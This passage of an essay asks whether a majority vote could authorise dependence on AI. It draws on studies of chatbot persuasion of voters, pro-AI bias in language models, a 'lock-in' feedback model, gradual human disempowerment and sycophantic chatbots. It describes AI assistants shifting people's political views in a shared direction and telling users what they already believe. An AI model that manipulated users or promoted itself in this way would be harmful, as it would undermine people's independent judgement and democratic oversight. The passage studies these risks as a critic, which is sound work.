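| Nobody errs and nobody is converted | 45 | 55 |
| 10 votes change by mistake, in both directions | 46 | 54 |
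| 10 votes change in the same direction | 55 | 45 |

Ten votes change in each of the last two rows, but the result changes only when all ten move the same way. Among a million voters, random changes like those in the middle row would typically shift the total by only a few hundred votes. A larger electorate therefore protects the result against random errors, but not against a shared influence that converts the same proportion of people. An investigator who interviewed voters one at a time would find that nine out of ten had no complaint.

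Chatbots can shift opinion by amounts that would matter in a close vote. AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026) describes experiments before three national elections. In Canada and Poland, chatbots that argued for a candidate moved opposition voters' attitudes and voting intentions by about 10 points. In the United States, a chatbot supporting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, and one supporting Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.51 points towards him.

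Voters can move 10 points on a scale without 10 in every 100 changing their vote, because many may only become slightly less hostile to a candidate. The participants also knew that the AI would try to persuade them, so Nature Asia (2025) cautions that the effects might differ in real politics. The chatbots pushed in opposite directions, and if both kinds were equally popular, some of their influence would cancel out. The invented vote therefore depends on the main assistants leaning the same way.

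Language models may share a leaning towards AI. Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus (2026), in *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models*, asked language models for advice about investments, studies, careers and start-ups. AI appeared in most of their lists of recommendations, and usually came first when it did. Changing only a job's title to one related to AI raised the salary the models predicted by about 10%. The invented vote concerns the same subject as this shared leaning, but the experiments tested the models, not how their advice affects people. AI may also have been a sensible recommendation in some of those cases.

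Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) use a mathematical model in *The Lock-in Hypothesis* to show how a shared adviser could stop people's errors from cancelling out. In the model, many users estimate a quantity from their own imperfect observations and tell the same AI adviser what they think. The adviser combines their beliefs and reports the result. Each user treats the report as independent evidence, even though it includes her own opinion, so she counts that opinion twice. The adviser then learns from her increased confidence and passes it on to other users.

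What happens next depends on how many users there are and how far they and the adviser trust each other:

number of users × adviser's trust in each user × each user's trust in the adviser

Trust here is the weight each side gives to the other's stated confidence, where 1 means taking it at face value. If the number of users multiplied by the two trust values is 1 or less, everyone eventually reaches the truth. If it is above 1, they become confident in a false answer. With 100 users, the product reaches 1 when each side's trust in the other is only 0.1.

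Real users can check facts elsewhere, and they may give less weight to an adviser that speaks for a large crowd. Whether to depend on AI is also partly a question of values, and such questions may have no true answer. Qiu and colleagues looked for signs of the loop in conversations from about 167,000 users of a site that gave access to ChatGPT's models. Over time, the moral, political and religious ideas in messages to GPT-4 became less varied, but those in messages to GPT-3.5 became more varied on the main measure. Variety also tended to fall faster after a new version of a model came out. The researchers call this early-stage evidence, and they don't know why the drops occurred.

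### When the culture changes

A vote counts the preferences people have at the time, which come partly from their culture. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that humanity could permanently lose its influence over the economy, culture and the state without any AI system seizing power. This could happen if people and institutions just kept following their own incentives to hand things over to AI.

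Kulveit and colleagues treat culture as a set of ideas, customs and values that compete to spread. Until now these have needed people to carry them, which has limited the harm they could do. A useful recipe spreads because it feeds people, while a sect that starves its members eventually has nobody left to pass on its beliefs. This protection has never been complete, and many harmful ideologies have lasted a long time. But if AI systems come to create, choose and pass on much of a culture, Kulveit and colleagues think ideas could thrive even while they ruin the people who hold them.

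AI could also speed up cultural change. Societies learn slowly to resist harmful new things, as they did with spam email, and might not have time to adapt to one before the next arrived. Opting out would become harder as conversation and entertainment came to depend on AI, which is how a product market trap forms.

Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that culture shapes what people want as well as reflecting it. They point out that the modern Western belief in individual freedom would have seemed wrong or incomprehensible to many earlier cultures. The great importance placed on individual consent belongs to the same tradition, so people in a culture that AI had changed might stop asking whether anyone had consented. Kulveit and colleagues think it is still possible to judge how a culture affects people's welfare, whatever they have learned to want.

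They don't expect the milder outcomes to look disastrous. Human art might flourish while people lost the ability to steer the wider culture. They compare this to the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose artists now have better tools and larger audiences but whose cultures are marginal in the countries where they live.

This argument rests on mechanisms and historical parallels and doesn't measure how far the change has gone. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, objects that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI. The argument about culture also depends on AI replacing people as the audience as well as the authors, because as long as a song needs human listeners, they can still get tired of it.

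### Can a vote authorise dependence?

Kulveit and colleagues doubt that more democracy would be enough to solve the problem. They suggest that direct democracy could leave a state more exposed to a culture that had drifted away from people's interests. If voters' assistants had taught them to see decisions as chores, their approval would have the same weakness as the changed Bridget's.

This would be harder to discover about an electorate. Bridget's friends could compare her with people who never used the assistant, but if nearly everyone uses one, few people are left for comparison. A government could ask the question before most people had come to rely on AI, or count the votes of heavy and light users separately. A large gap between the two groups would be a reason to look at how light users' opinions changed when they became heavy users, but it wouldn't prove that AI had caused the gap,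 since people who like AI use it more.

Not every conversion counts against the result, either. If an assistant gave the 10 converts a true and relevant argument, they changed their minds in the way voters should. The vote is in doubt if they changed their minds because every assistant they consulted left out the case against dependence.

Even without any influence, a majority vote isn't everyone's consent. In the invented vote, 45 people refused. A majority can normally bind people who voted against it because they can campaign and win next time, but a vote for permanent dependence takes that chance away. Such a vote resembles Mill's example of a person selling himself into slavery, except that it also binds people who refused and people not yet born.

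A society could require a two-thirds majority, which would have blocked the proposal at 55 votes. But that rule protects whatever arrangement already exists. If people had drifted into dependence on AI over twenty years, those who wanted to end that dependence would need two-thirds of the vote. An approval that expires would work better, provided enough people stayed practiced at managing without AI in case the next vote went the other way.

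### How serious is the problem?

Much reliance on AI, such as using it to write code or summarise contracts, has little to do with people's values and needn't change them. This greatly weakens the concern about culture, but it weakens the concern about traps less, because people compete at work. Sharma and colleagues expect that people will have to compete with teams of humans and AI before they compete with AI alone. If such teams win even when their work doesn't reflect their members' values, important work could drift away from what people care about.

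Severe cases are also rare, as the Claude conversations showed. That is strong evidence against any claim that AI is overpowering most people's judgement. But the 10 converts needn't be severe cases, because people who were already close to accepting need only change their minds slightly. Moderate or severe potential for distortion also became more common between late 2024 and late 2025 among the conversations that users had rated. Sharma and colleagues don't know why, though the kind of people who leave ratings may have changed.

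The diversity of people and systems is a better answer to the vote example. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (2026) reports that most larger models lean slightly to the left, but that sycophantic chatbots tend to confirm what each user already believes. A chatbot that agreed with everybody would strengthen the views of both the 45 supporters and the 55 opponents, so the proposal would still fail.

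People don't always act on what a chatbot tells them. Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, had people discuss a donation with an AI adviser, with a human or not at all. Participants found the AI more convincing than the human, but donations didn't differ between the three groups. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* indicates that people are also harder to persuade when they think a chatbot is biased. But knowing that a machine wrote something is not enough to protect them. In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, policy messages moved readers almost 10 points on a 100-point scale, and labelling the messages as AI-written made no significant difference.

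No one has observed a common shift large enough to decide a vote, but these findings don't rule one out, since one conversation about a donation is weak evidence about the effects of years of advice. Different companies' assistants could also give different answers on most topics and still all present AI favourably.

Finally, voters in democracies have always been influenced, and if influence alone invalidated a vote, no election would ever have been valid. Newspapers have even campaigned against laws to regulate newspapers, and nobody thinks their readers' votes on the matter were void. A vote to rely on AI for ten years, in a society with competing assistants and plenty of people who don't use them, would have about as much authority as any other vote. But people who voted for permanent dependence could not reverse it, whereas the newspaper readers could buy a rival paper and vote again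 a few years later.
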